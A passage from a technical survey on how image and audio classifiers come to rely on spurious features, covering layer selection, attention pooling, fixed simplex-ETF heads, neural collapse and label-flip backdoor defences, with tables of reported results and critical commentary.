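where D is the mean squared distance between the feature vectors of two sets of examples. The score is 0 when test examples lie as far from the training examples as those lie from each other. On CelebA and MultiCelebA, minority groups had much higher scores in the last layer than in earlier ones. A head fitted to the training set is therefore more likely to work on new examples if it reads an earlier layer.

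Other results suggest that the last layer had lost information. With plenty of data from the test distribution, classifiers trained on an earlier layer of a ResNet outperformed those trained on the last layer by 16.8 points on Colored MNIST and 6.3 on MultiCelebA. Uselis and Oh found similar results with nonlinear classifiers and after controlling for the number of features in each layer. The gains for vision transformers were much smaller, at 1.1 points on Colored MNIST.

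Instead of choosing one layer, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, combined features from all of them. After ordinary training, they joined every layer's features into one long vector and fitted a linear classifier with a group-lasso penalty,

λ Σ_j ‖w_j‖

where w_j contains the weights from feature j to all the classes. This penalty tends to remove whole features at a time. They kept the features with the largest ‖w_j‖ and fitted a new head to them on group-balanced data.

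| Dataset | DFR | All-layer DFR |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.0% | 88.6% |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 67.3% | 69.7% |
| Waterbirds | 92.8% | 90.9% |

The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs. The loss of 1.9 points on Waterbirds is several times that variation, although Hameed and colleagues describe the result as very close to DFR's. Adding features makes it easier for the head to overfit a small balanced set, which is a disadvantage when the last layer already contains the features needed for classification.

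Most of the features that the method selected on HAM10000 came from the later layers. When it used unbalanced data for selection instead, it chose more features from the early layers, perhaps because simple spurious features are easiest to read there. Using earlier layers therefore does not necessarily reduce reliance on spurious features.

### Retraining the pooling layer

The last layer of a convolutional network's convolutional stack produces a grid of activations for each channel, and global average pooling usually then replaces each grid with its average. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) argues that this averaging mixes core and spurious features that were still separate in the grid.

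One study used a ten-class version of Dominoes, with the handwritten digit above the object. Suppose a channel responds to the digit with strength t in the top half of the grid and to the object with strength b in the bottom half. Pooling gives (t + b)/2, so any weight the head puts on this average applies equally to the digit and the object. The head could cancel the digit by subtracting another channel that mixes the two in different proportions, but this also weakens the useful signal relative to the noise.

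Deep Attention Reweighting (DAR) replaces the plain average with a weighted one,

h_j = Σ_l a_jl·A_jl

where A_jl is the activation of channel j at location l. A small attention module computes the weights a_jl from the image's own activations. With a weight of 0 on the top half and 1 on the bottom half, the example gives b alone. DAR trains this module and a new head on a small balanced set while the convolutional layers stay frozen.

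Chew and Wang measured reliance by replacing either the object or the digit with one from another image and recording how much the output changed. Their core effect percentage is the average of E_core/(E_core + E_spu), where E_core and E_spu are the sizes of the output change from replacing the core feature and the spurious feature.

| Parts retrained on balanced data | Core effect percentage |
|---|---|
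| None (ERM) | 69.9% |
| Head (DFR) | 81.6% |
| Head with an extra layer | 83.0% |
| Head and last convolutional layer | 85.7% |
| Head and attention pooling (DAR) | 95.2% |

Chew and Wang trained a network on data without the correlation, and it scored 95.6%. DAR therefore removed nearly all the measurable reliance on the digit.

The main comparison used a ResNet-18 trained from random weights for 200 epochs on each of six datasets, so the core feature could not have come from ImageNet pretraining. DFR and DAR then had the same 1,000 balanced images, which the comparison methods also had in their ordinary training data. The table shows average accuracy on the minority groups, a more lenient measure than worst-group accuracy. Spawrious consists of generated pictures of dogs, and SpuCoAnimals has four classes of animals. UrbanCars has two spurious features, the background and a nearby object.

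| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR | DAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.6% | 79.0% |
| Spawrious | 89.2% | 95.0% | 94.6% | 98.6% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 76.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| SpuCoAnimals | 39.8% | 65.3% | 63.2% | 67.1% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 95.0% | 96.2% | 97.4% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 82.2% | 87.1% | 89.7% |

DAR beats DFR on every dataset, by 1.2 to 4.0 points. The smaller differences, on Waterbirds and CelebA, are not much larger than the variation between the three runs. Group DRO beats DAR on Waterbirds. DAR can't make up for features that the frozen convolutional layers didn't learn.

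The attention module adds trainable weights, so DAR might do better just because it has more capacity. As a control, Chew and Wang retrained the last convolutional layer along with the head, which trains many more weights than DAR does. On SpuCoAnimals, this did only slightly better than DFR and worse than DAR. The control is imperfect because the extra weights can also overfit 1,000 images. Colored MNIST provides better evidence about the mechanism. The color in that dataset covers the digit itself, so selecting locations cannot separate the two, and DAR did about as well as DFR.

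Chew and Wang also combined DAR with spectral decoupling, a training loss that Pezeshki and colleagues had proposed to counter the tendency of easy features to suppress the learning of others. For two classes with a single score f(x), it adds a penalty on the size of the score:

ℓ(f(x), y) + (λ/2)·f(x)²

With ordinary cross-entropy, a model can keep reducing its loss by growing more confident in predictions based on an easy feature. Spectral decoupling penalizes this confidence, which is meant to leave more incentive to learn other features. On SpuCoAnimals, training the extractor with this loss improved both DFR and DAR, and DAR still did better than DFR. Chew and Wang plot the gain but don't state its size. The result still suggests that better features and better pooling solve different parts of the problem. Spectral decoupling is unlikely to be enough by itself, because Lim and colleagues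 found that a model can still prefer the shortcut when large outputs are penalized.

### Learning the extractor without labels

Incorrect labels affect the features as well as the head, because the extractor's error signal, Wᵀ(p − y), depends on the recorded label y. Training moves the features of a dog mislabelled as a cat towards those of the cats. Once a large network fits every training label, those features may lie among the features of real cats, with no sign of the error.

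*Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) measures how much this hinders a search for bad labels. It studies FLIP, an attack that plants a backdoor in a network by changing only labels. A backdoor makes the network assign any image that contains a particular pattern, the trigger, to the attacker's chosen class. FLIP selects the labels to change so that training on them moves the network's weights along nearly the same path as training on images with the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, changing 1,500 of the 50,000 labels gave the attack a success rate of 99.7%.

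Their audit gives each training image a suspicion score, the share of its 20 nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label. They kept this test and the labels the same and changed only the features. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the probability that a changed label gets a higher score than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for an attack that makes dogs count as cats:

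| Features | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| DINOv2, pretrained without labels and frozen | 0.967 |
| Same network as in the first row, trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The supervised features in the first row score low because the small network fit the corrupted labels. The last row shows that the small network's features work very well when the labels are clean, so the advantage of DINOv2, a large public image encoder, does not come mainly from its size or pretraining data. A defender can't use the features in the last row, because anyone with clean labels has no need for an audit.

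A good detection score does not guarantee a safe model. Dey and Islam deleted the examples that each detection method flagged as suspicious, then retrained the network. An audit that compared each image with the average DINOv2 features of each class removed the attack on one pair of classes, but left about a quarter of it on the other three. Confident Learning, an established method for finding label errors, had a higher AUROC than the audit on two of the four pairs, but on the dog and cat pair, the attack succeeded 2.6 times as often against its retrained model as against the audit's.

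Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, avoid the corrupted labels while training the extractor in the first place. They mainly consider attacks that also alter images, for instance by stamping a small square onto 5% of the training images and giving those images the attacker's label. The square is then a spurious feature that someone has planted on purpose. Their defence has three stages:

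1. Train the extractor with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses no labels. It makes the features of two altered copies of the same image similar to each other and different from those of other images.
2. Freeze the extractor and fit a head to all the labelled examples, including the poisoned ones. Use a loss that tolerates wrong labels, and keep the half of the examples with the lowest loss.
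3. Fine-tune the whole network on that half with labels and on the other half without them.

The random crops and other alterations in the first stage damage the trigger, and without labels nothing connects it to the attacker's class. An image of a dog with the square therefore lies near other dog images in feature space. Its false label makes it an outlier with a high loss, and the second stage uses that loss to filter it out.

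The table shows results on CIFAR-10 for the attack with the square. Attack success is the share of images from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's class once they contain the trigger.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint training | 94.9% | 100% |
| Full defence, but with an extractor trained on the labels | 93.7% | 100% |
| Frozen self-supervised extractor, ordinary head | 82.3% | 5.2% |
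| Full defence | 92.4% | 1.0% |

The second and fourth rows differ only in how the extractor learns its features, and this determines whether the defence works. With a self-supervised extractor, even a head trained on every poisoned label hardly learns the trigger. Some of the 5.2% must be ordinary mistakes, because a model that misclassifies 18% of clean images would assign about 2% to any given wrong class. Freezing the extractor lowers the accuracy in that row, but the last stage recovers most of the loss.

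Huang and colleagues also tried an attack designed against their defence. They used their own self-supervised extractor to optimize a trigger so that the poisoned images would form a separate cluster. The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time against ordinary training but only 1.0% of the time against the defence, probably because the defender's extractor started from different random weights.

These results may not carry over to natural shortcuts. Cropping can cut out or distort a small square, but most crops of a bird at sea still contain water. A self-supervised extractor will probably learn the background along with the bird, and an ordinary head would still use the background to predict the label. Training without labels can preserve a core feature that training with labels would suppress, but the head still needs balanced data or some other correction.

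Changing the features is also not enough if the head can adapt to them. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), a network has an extra branch that serves as a trap for the backdoor. During training on CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell to 0% in the original branch and stayed at 100% in the trap. Separating only the features of the two branches failed against every attack in the comparison, because the classifier adapted and learned the backdoor anyway. Separating only their predictions failed against the more complex attacks. (Fixing the head before training begins is another way to stop it from adapting.)

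### Heads and extractors in audio models

In few-shot classification, it is especially hard to tell whether the feature extractor or the classifier is at fault. The model gets one or five labelled examples of each new class, called the support set, and then has to classify further examples. *SpurAudio* (Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem, 2026) uses sounds such as coughing, mixed with an unrelated background, such as a siren or church bells, that is 8 decibels quieter. Two annotators checked the mixtures by ear and kept 16,378 of about 50,000.

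In the ordinary tasks, each class has the same backgrounds in the support set and the test clips. In the shifted tasks, the backgrounds change in the test clips, and a class may appear with a background that belonged to another class in the support set. Abu Ayoub and colleagues measure reliance on the background by the difference in accuracy between the two. Many methods with similar accuracy on the ordinary tasks lost very different amounts of accuracy on the shifted ones.

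To find out why, Abu Ayoub and colleagues swapped heads and extractors between methods. They also paired large, frozen pretrained audio models with many different heads. The large models still lost accuracy when the backgrounds changed, so a small extractor is not the explanation. The researchers attribute the differences between methods to how the features and the head work together.

This can happen even when the head learns no weights. One common type of head averages the support features of each class and assigns a new clip to the class with the nearest average. Suppose the features of a clip are roughly the sum u + v, where u describes the main sound and v the background. The support set has one coughing clip, u₁ + v₁, and one pig clip, u₂ + v₂. A new clip of coughing over the pig clip's background is u₁ + v₂. Its distance is |v₂ − v₁| from the coughing clip and |u₁ − u₂| from the pig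 clip, so the head misclassifies it whenever the two backgrounds differ more in feature space than the two sounds do.

The extractor has kept the core feature, but this error depends on the scale it gives each feature. A different head could ignore v, but it can't tell from one example per class which difference matters. A pooling method like DAR might not help much either, because the two sounds can overlap in time and frequency, as color and digit overlap in Colored MNIST. An extractor that shrank background differences would help any head that relies on distances, whereas DFR would need support clips of each sound over several backgrounds.

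## Training the extractor against a fixed classifier head

The methods so far mostly take the features from ordinary training and correct how the model uses them. The reverse approach is to fix the head W before training and train only the extractor φ. The extractor still receives its error signal Wᵀ(p − y) through the head, but the head can no longer adapt to whichever feature the extractor learns first. A fixed head could therefore plausibly reduce reliance on spurious features.

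This method chooses one vector per class before training, either as random orthogonal vectors or as a simplex equiangular tight frame (ETF), and uses them as the rows of W. It then leaves W out of the optimizer and trains φ as usual. For a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, fixing W removes only 4,096 of more than 20 million trainable weights.

### The simplex ETF

A simplex ETF is a set of K unit vectors that point as far away from each other as possible. The vectors are the columns of

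M = √(K/(K−1)) · U · (I − (1/K)·11ᵀ)

where I is the K × K identity matrix, 1 is a column of K ones, and U is a d × K matrix with orthonormal columns. The bracket subtracts the average of the K vectors from each of them, the square root restores their length to 1, and U rotates the result into the d-dimensional feature space. The head is W = Mᵀ, usually multiplied by a constant.

With K = 3 and U = I, the square root is 1.225 and the three vectors are

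- m₁ = (0.816, −0.408, −0.408)
- m₂ = (−0.408, 0.816, −0.408)
- m₃ = (−0.408, −0.408, 0.816)

Each has length 1, and the cosine between any two is −0.333 − 0.333 + 0.167 = −0.5. They lie in a plane at 120° to each other.

The fixed head's K unit vectors are as far apart as K unit vectors with equal pairwise cosines can be. If each pair has cosine c, the squared length of the vectors' sum is K + K(K−1)c. This can't be negative, so c is at least −1/(K−1). For two classes, as in Waterbirds, the minimum is −1, and the head consists of two opposite vectors. For 1,000 classes, it is about −0.001, so the vectors are almost orthogonal.

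An ETF head and a head of orthogonal vectors are nearly equivalent under cross-entropy loss. Subtracting the average vector from every row of the orthogonal head shifts all the class scores by the same amount, so the predicted probabilities stay the same. The two heads then differ only by a scale factor of √(K/(K−1)), which is 1.05 for ten classes.

A fixed head can also express any classifier that a learned head can. Suppose ordinary training has produced a head V and features h. If the extractor outputs √((K−1)/K)·U·V·h instead of h, the fixed head gives the same scores as V·h, apart from the same shift in every class's score. The extractor only has to apply one more linear map, though training may not find this solution.

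### Neural collapse

The reason for choosing an ETF is that ordinary training tends towards one by itself. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of convolutional network on seven image datasets with equal class sizes. They continued for up to 350 epochs, long after the networks had fitted nearly all the training images, and observed four changes, which they call neural collapse:

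1. The features of each class shrink towards their mean, so the covariance within classes approaches zero.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, approach equal lengths and pairwise cosines of −1/(K−1), which makes them a simplex ETF.
3. The rows of the head line up with the class means.
4. The network ends up choosing the class whose mean is nearest to the example's features.

Real networks only approach the state in which the head is an ETF, as Hill and colleagues' measurements showed. *Optical-Guided Neural Collapse for SAR Few-Shot Class Incremental Learning* (2026) cites similar criticism that networks rarely collapse completely without extra regularization. This weakens the argument that there is little point in learning the head because it will become an ETF anyway.

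Spurious correlations interfere with collapse too. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained a network on Corrupted CIFAR-10, where 95% of the images in each class share one type of corruption, such as blur or noise. For about 60 epochs, the features moved quickly towards an ETF while accuracy rose on images with the usual corruption for their class. Progress towards the ETF then stalled. By epoch 500 the network had also fitted the exceptions in the training set, but its accuracy on new exceptions was still low, so it had mostly memorized the training ones. On the original, uncorrupted CIFAR-10, the features continued to collapse.

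Even complete collapse wouldn't show that a network ignores the spurious feature. In the Waterbirds training set, it would mean that the 56 waterbirds on land have the same features as the waterbirds on water. The extractor could produce this same geometry by recognizing the birds, or by using the background for most images and memorizing the 56 exceptions.

### The effect on accuracy

*Guiding Neural Collapse* (Markou, Ajanthan and Gould, 2024) compared a learned head with a fixed ETF and a "nearest ETF", which moves the head at every step to the ETF closest to the current class means. The table shows median test accuracy over five runs of 200 epochs. VGG13 is an older type of convolutional network, and STL-10 is a small dataset of photographs in ten classes.

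| Dataset and network | Learned head | Fixed ETF | Nearest ETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.0% | 84.5% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 90.3% | 72.5% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 51.3% | 48.0% | 50.5% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG13 | 67.5% | 62.8% | 67.1% |
| STL-10, ResNet-50 | 63.6% | 64.3% | 62.8% |
| STL-10, VGG13 | 81.6% | 79.5% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 60.0% | 61.5% | 65.4% |

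Fixing the head raised accuracy by up to 1.5 points in three cases and lowered it by 2 to 18 points in the other four. The largest drop, with VGG13 on CIFAR-10, came from failed training runs. Test accuracy ranged from 57% to 91% between runs, and median training accuracy was only 79%.

Markou and colleagues attribute the difficulty to rotating the features to match an arbitrary ETF, a step that the nearest ETF avoids. The arbitrary ETF they chose may have made this harder because it used only the first K features, whereas a random rotation spreads each class vector over all of them.

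The choice of rotation can also affect test performance. *Towards Demystifying the Generalization Behaviors When Neural Collapse Emerges* (2023) reports training a network ten times against equivalent ETFs that differed only in their rotation or in which class got which vector. Every run fitted the training set perfectly, but performance on the test set varied. All these heads have the same angles between class vectors, so the angles alone do not determine what the extractor learns.

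### The two-feature example with a fixed head

In the two-layer linear network discussed earlier, with extractor U and head v, joint training changes the effective weights at the rate (|v|²·I + UᵀU)·g. Fixing v removes the second term, which leaves

dw/dt = |v|²·g

This is how a single layer learns, apart from the constant |v|², which only changes the speed. The self-reinforcing term is gone, so when the gradient is (1, 0), the network adds weight only to the bird. Joint training also added some to the background.

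Even with a fixed head, the first step favours the background. The initial gradient is still (0.5, 0.9), so the background's weight grows 1.8 times as fast as the bird's, and the model misclassifies waterbirds on land. This preference comes from the size of the background feature and its correlation with the label, which fixing the head doesn't change. Fixing the head only prevents joint training from making the imbalance worse. In the jointly trained version with one hidden unit per feature, the ratio of the bird's weight to the background's reached 1 : 6.3 by the time the bird's weight had grown tenfold. With a fixed head that weights both units equally, the ratio stays at 1 : 1.8 while the gradient is constant.

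An ETF head gives the same result for any number of classes. Let B = WU be the matrix of effective weights and G the negative gradient of the loss with respect to B. With W fixed, B changes at the rate WWᵀG. For an ETF,

WWᵀ = (K/(K−1))·(I − (1/K)·11ᵀ)

The bracket leaves G unchanged because the errors y − p sum to zero over the classes. B therefore changes at the rate (K/(K−1))·G, so it again trains like a single layer, but at a different speed. The ETF is symmetric across classes, but it does not favor core features over spurious ones.

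These calculations illustrate a linear model and are not a theorem about real networks. One complication makes the fixed head look less useful. If the extractor itself has two layers, U₁ followed by U₂, fixing v gives

dw/dt = |U₂ᵀv|²·g + |v|²·U₁ᵀU₁·g

The second term is self-reinforcing, like the term that fixing the head removed, but it comes from the two layers inside the extractor. A ResNet-50 has dozens of layers that can reinforce each other this way, and fixing the head stops only the last layer from doing so.

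A nonlinear or pretrained extractor could also make the choice of head matter. Suppose the extractor already has separate units for bird and background, and training only changes their strength. Each effective weight then grows in proportion to the square of its fixed head weight. With head weights of 2 for the bird and 1 for the background, the first step gives 4 × 0.5 = 2 for the bird and 0.9 for the background. Swapping the head weights gives 0.5 for the bird and 3.6 for the background. A single random head can therefore help or harm by chance, which is one reason to redraw the head during training.

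In networks with ReLU neurons, fixing the head changes how fast both features grow. LaBonte and Muthukumar's theorem about the XOR model covers only joint training, so it doesn't show which feature would benefit from a fixed head.

### Fixed heads for rare classes

The best-developed use of fixed heads is for classes of very different sizes. In *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) explain that the gradient on a class's row in a learned head pulls it towards that class's features and pushes it away from the features of all other classes. A rare class has few examples, so its row is mostly pushed. Two rare classes get pushed in nearly the same direction, so their rows can merge, which makes the classes hard to tell apart. A fixed ETF prevents this because its rows can't move.

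They proved that with a fixed ETF, the features that minimize the cross-entropy loss line up exactly with their class vectors, however imbalanced the classes are. The proof treats each training example's features as free variables with limited length, a common simplification in the theory of neural collapse that leaves out the input. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether an extractor recognizes birds or recognizes backgrounds and memorizes the exceptions.

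The fixed head alone had mixed results in the experiments. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. The ratio is the number of images in the smallest class divided by the number in the largest, so 0.005 means 25 images against 5,000.

| Smallest class / largest class | Learned head | Fixed ETF |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 66.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.01 | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| 0.02 | 77.6% | 79.5% |
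| 0.1 | 87.4% | 87.2% |
| 1 (balanced) | 93.1% | 92.6% |

The fixed head helped a little at moderate imbalance and lost more than six points at the most extreme. To improve it, Yang, Chen and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with a squared loss. If the class vectors and features have lengths a and b, this loss is

(1/(2ab))·(w_c·h − ab)²

where w_c is the vector of the correct class and h is the example's feature vector. It pulls h towards w_c and has no term that pushes h away from the other vectors, since those already point elsewhere. With this loss, accuracy at a ratio of 0.005 rose to 71.9%, compared with 67.3% for a learned head with cross-entropy in the same comparison. Averaged over four datasets, the gain was 2.0 points for ResNet and 1.1 for DenseNet, another convolutional network.

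These gains can't be attributed to the fixed head alone, because the method also changes the loss and sets the length of each class vector according to the size of the class. On an imbalanced version of ImageNet, much of the benefit was faster training. The lead over a learned head was 7.2 points after 90 epochs but only 0.4 after 180.

Success with rare classes doesn't imply success with rare groups. A fixed ETF keeps the head's rows for waterbirds and landbirds from merging, but waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water have the same label and so share one row. The background can still determine whether an image matches the waterbird row or the landbird row. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not test this case.

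### Transfer to other datasets

Researchers have also proposed fixed heads to learn features that transfer better to new tasks. In *Deep Neural Network Models Trained with a Fixed Random Classifier Transfer Better*, Tiomoko Ali, Michieli and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 on ImageNet with either a learned head or a head fixed as a randomly rotated ETF, then fine-tuned each network on other image datasets. The table shows accuracy for both networks.

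| Target dataset | ResNet-50, learned | ResNet-50, fixed | ResNet-101, learned | ResNet-101, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 38.1% | 60.3% | 37.1% | 57.0% |
| Textures (DTD) | 29.1% | 40.9% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Pets | 40.5% | 48.3% | 46.5% | 53.2% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 95.1% | 94.4% | 95.6% | 95.0% |
| STL-10 | 60.0% | 63.7% | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.6% | 62.3% | 59.9% | 62.4% |
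| CIFAR-10 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |

Tiomoko Ali and colleagues classify the datasets in the first four rows as far from ImageNet. The fixed head gains 6 to 22 points on three of them but loses slightly on house numbers with both networks, although they write that it consistently wins on these datasets.

These gains call for caution because the baselines are very weak. Fine-tuned ImageNet networks of this kind usually exceed 90% on both Flowers and Pets. The fixed head may only have made the network easier to fine-tune under the chosen settings, and the results could be quite different if the baselines reached the usual accuracy.

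As an explanation, Tiomoko Ali and colleagues suggest that the fixed head removes variation within classes, which makes the network rely on features that separate the classes. After fine-tuning on Flowers, the average variance within classes was 0.01 per feature with the fixed head and 0.16 with the learned one. They don't report this variance relative to the distance between classes, though, so the fixed-head network might just produce smaller feature values.

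More importantly, better transfer is not evidence that a network relies less on spurious features. A network can do better on Flowers because its features capture more detail in the petals or in each flower's typical surroundings. The experiment doesn't test groups of images in which a spurious feature and the label disagree, or alter backgrounds to see whether predictions change. Its results are evidence only about how useful the features are for new tasks under one set of training conditions.

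### Supplying the spurious feature as a fixed input

Wang and colleagues did measure performance on examples that break the correlation. Their method, ETF-Debias, uses an ETF in a different way. It learns the head as usual and fixes a set of extra features, called primes, that tell the head the value of the spurious feature. With this information already available, the extractor has less reason to learn it. The method works as follows:

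1. Before training, create a random simplex ETF with one vector for each value of the spurious feature, such as one for water and one for land.
2. For each training image, compute its features with φ, look up the vector for its background, and attach the vector to the features.
3. Train the extractor and head on the combined features with cross-entropy. An additional loss trains the head to predict the background from the prime.
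4. At test time, replace the prime with zeros and predict from the extractor's features alone.

ETF-Debias therefore needs the value of the spurious feature for every training image, like group DRO. It needs no such labels at test time.

The two-feature example shows why this can work. Suppose the head has learned to predict from the prime with 95% confidence, which is the best it can do from the background. The gradient on the extractor's weight for the background is then 2 × (0.95 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.95) = 0, because the small errors on the many majority examples cancel the large errors on the few minority ones. The extractor now learns only the bird, but slowly, because the bird's gradient (0.095) is as weak as in ordinary training at the same point. Unlike in ordinary training, the head's reliance on the background is tied to the prime, which the method removes at test time.

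The head can also rely on the prime too much. If it predicts from the prime with 99% confidence, the background's gradient becomes 2 × (0.95 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.99) = −0.08. The extractor learns to treat water as evidence for a landbird, which compensates for the overconfident prediction from the prime during training, but this reversed shortcut remains after the prime is removed. The additional loss makes this more likely, because the prime identifies the background with certainty. Its strength α must therefore be chosen carefully, although Wang and colleagues report good results for values from 0 to 1.

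The next table shows test accuracy when 5% of the training images break the correlation. For the other debiasing methods in the comparison, it gives the best result among those that use labels for the spurious feature and the best among those that don't. In Biased FFHQ, a dataset of faces, the label is age and the spurious feature is gender. In Dogs & Cats, the spurious feature is the animal's color. BAR contains pictures of actions such as climbing, and the spurious feature is the place.

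| Dataset | ERM | Best without spurious labels | Best with spurious labels | ETF-Debias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 74.2% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 91.4% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 39.5% | 57.9% | 62.4% | 65.3% |
| Biased FFHQ | 78.9% | 87.4% | 84.8% | 94.0% |
| Dogs & Cats | 76.6% | 88.6% | 89.1% | 92.2% |
| BAR | 79.3% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 83.7% |

ETF-Debias has the highest accuracy on all five datasets, with a clear lead on Biased FFHQ and practically none on Colored MNIST. However, the comparison doesn't include group DRO or DFR, which can use the same labels, so it can't show whether primes are a better use of those labels than balancing the groups.

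The test sets for the last three datasets contain only images that break the correlation. High accuracy on them rules out strong reliance on the original shortcut, but relying on the reversed shortcut would also raise accuracy. Adding images that follow the correlation would show whether a model relies on the reversed shortcut.

The first two test sets include both kinds. Wang and colleagues state that half of the images follow the correlation, but their results suggest a much smaller share. With only 0.5% exceptions in training, ERM scored 17.1% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. If it relied on the corruption, it should have classified nearly all of that half correctly and scored about 50%. The test images more likely have random corruptions, so about one in ten follows the correlation. In that case, a reversed shortcut would still lower accuracy only slightly.

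Wang and colleagues tested whether the ETF matters by replacing it with random vectors of the same dimension, and accuracy dropped sharply. This is surprising because two random vectors in d dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 1/√d, so they are well separated when d is large. A difference in length between the two kinds of prime could also explain the drop. The method depends mainly on the label for the spurious feature, since without it there is no prime to look up.

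### Using one ETF across environments

A fixed ETF can also serve as a common target for data from different environments, meaning parts of the dataset where the spurious feature relates to the label in different ways. In *Neural Collapse Inspired Feature Alignment for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) infer these environments instead of requiring labels for them. They train a separate model for each environment and assign every image to the environment whose model gives it the highest likelihood. They alternate between assigning environments and training a mask that is meant to keep only the relevant parts of each image. They train the mask to make the features collapse to the same ETF in every environment.

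Suppose waterbirds mostly appear on water in one environment and on land in another. A mask that kept only the background would have to send water towards the waterbird vector in the first environment and towards the landbird vector in the second. It can't do this because both environments share one ETF, which gives the features the same meaning in each. A mask that keeps the bird can meet the requirement in both. The requirement penalizes the background only if it predicts different labels in different environments.

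Chen and colleagues report significantly better performance under changed conditions on four datasets. Their method combines the ETF with inferred environments and a learned mask, so the improvement is not evidence that a fixed head alone would help.

### Unfamiliar inputs and new classes

In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) found that stronger collapse helps a network recognize unfamiliar inputs but makes its features less useful for learning new classes. They trained networks on 100 ImageNet classes and tested them on eight other datasets. They inserted two layers, called the projector, between the extractor and a learned head, and fixed the projector's weights as simplex ETFs. They also trained the extractor with a penalty that keeps its features spread out.

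The table compares the features before and after the projector. Lower values of NC₁, the measure that Hill and colleagues also used, mean stronger collapse. Harun and colleagues measured the error on new classes by fitting a new classifier to the frozen features. The last column is the share of unfamiliar images that the network accepts as familiar when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. ViT-Tiny is a small vision transformer.

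| Network | Features | NC₁ | Error on new classes | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | Extractor | 2.18 | 41.9% | 87.6% |
| VGG17 | After projector | 0.39 | 66.4% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-18 | Extractor | 1.76 | 47.7% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-18 | After projector | 0.34 | 63.1% | 69.7% |
| ViT-Tiny | Extractor | 5.77 | 52.6% | 90.9% |
| ViT-Tiny | After projector | 2.75 | 63.5% | 83.2% |

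The explanation is that collapse discards differences within a class. A network that gives all dogs the same features can easily separate flowers from dogs, but it has lost the details needed to distinguish two new breeds. However, the comparison doesn't isolate collapse as the cause. The projector comes after the extractor, so it can lose information but not add any, and later layers are usually more specialized even without collapse.

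A better test of the fixed weights compares two VGG17 networks that differ only in whether the projector is trainable. Fixing the projector reduced the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar from 74.0% to 65.1%, and the error on the original classes from 15.1% to 12.6%. Harun and colleagues don't report the error on new classes for this pair, so the evidence that a fixed ETF itself harms transfer is indirect.

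This finding seems to conflict with the large transfer gains that Tiomoko Ali and colleagues report for fixed heads, but the two studies measure transfer differently. Fine-tuning updates the whole network and can restore details that pretraining removed, while a classifier fitted to frozen features can use only the details that remain. Harun and colleagues also place the ETF layers after the features they intend to transfer, and use the penalty to protect those features from collapse.

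Tightly clustered classes may still be useful when the classes stay the same and only the conditions change. *HYPO* (Bai, Ming and colleagues, 2024) aims for low variation within classes and wide separation between them to learn features that work across domains. Discarding variation within a class can help here because that variation includes the differences between domains.

A waterbird on land is closer to this setting than to either of Harun and colleagues' tests, because its class and background are both familiar and only the combination is rare. A network could reliably reject pictures of flowers, or quickly learn new bird species, and still classify this bird by its background.

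## Training the extractor against random or weak classifiers

A fixed random head may weight the background more than the bird, in which case the extractor learns the background faster. If the head changes often, or was never trained on the images it has to classify, the extractor has to produce features that many heads can use rather than features that suit only one. Researchers have mostly tried this to make models work in unfamiliar conditions, and there is little direct evidence that it reduces reliance on spurious features.

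### Redrawing the head

The simplest version would draw a new random head at every training step. If the heads average to zero, this teaches the extractor nothing. Cross-entropy loss ℓ is a convex function of the class scores, so its average over many heads is at least its value at the average head:

E[ℓ(W·φ(x), y)] ≥ ℓ(E[W]·φ(x), y) = ℓ(0, y) = log K

The extractor reaches this minimum by setting every feature to zero. It can't do better, because a feature that counts towards "waterbird" under one head counts against it under another just as often.

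Heads that vary around a nonzero average do give the extractor a consistent signal. In the two-feature example, suppose the head's weights on bird and background both vary around 1. The extractor's first updates then average 0.5 for the bird and 0.9 for the background, the same as with a fixed head of (1, 1). Redrawing the head keeps the result from depending on a single draw, but the background still grows 1.8 times as fast as the bird.

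Keeping each random head for longer gives the extractor more time to adapt to it, but the extractor has to adapt again after every redraw. *DomainMix* (2020), a method for recognizing the same person in different camera images, regroups some of its training images every epoch, so the number of classes keeps changing. According to the paper, using a new random head every epoch may prevent convergence, so DomainMix keeps the weights for classes that stay the same and starts the others from weights that already favour the right class.

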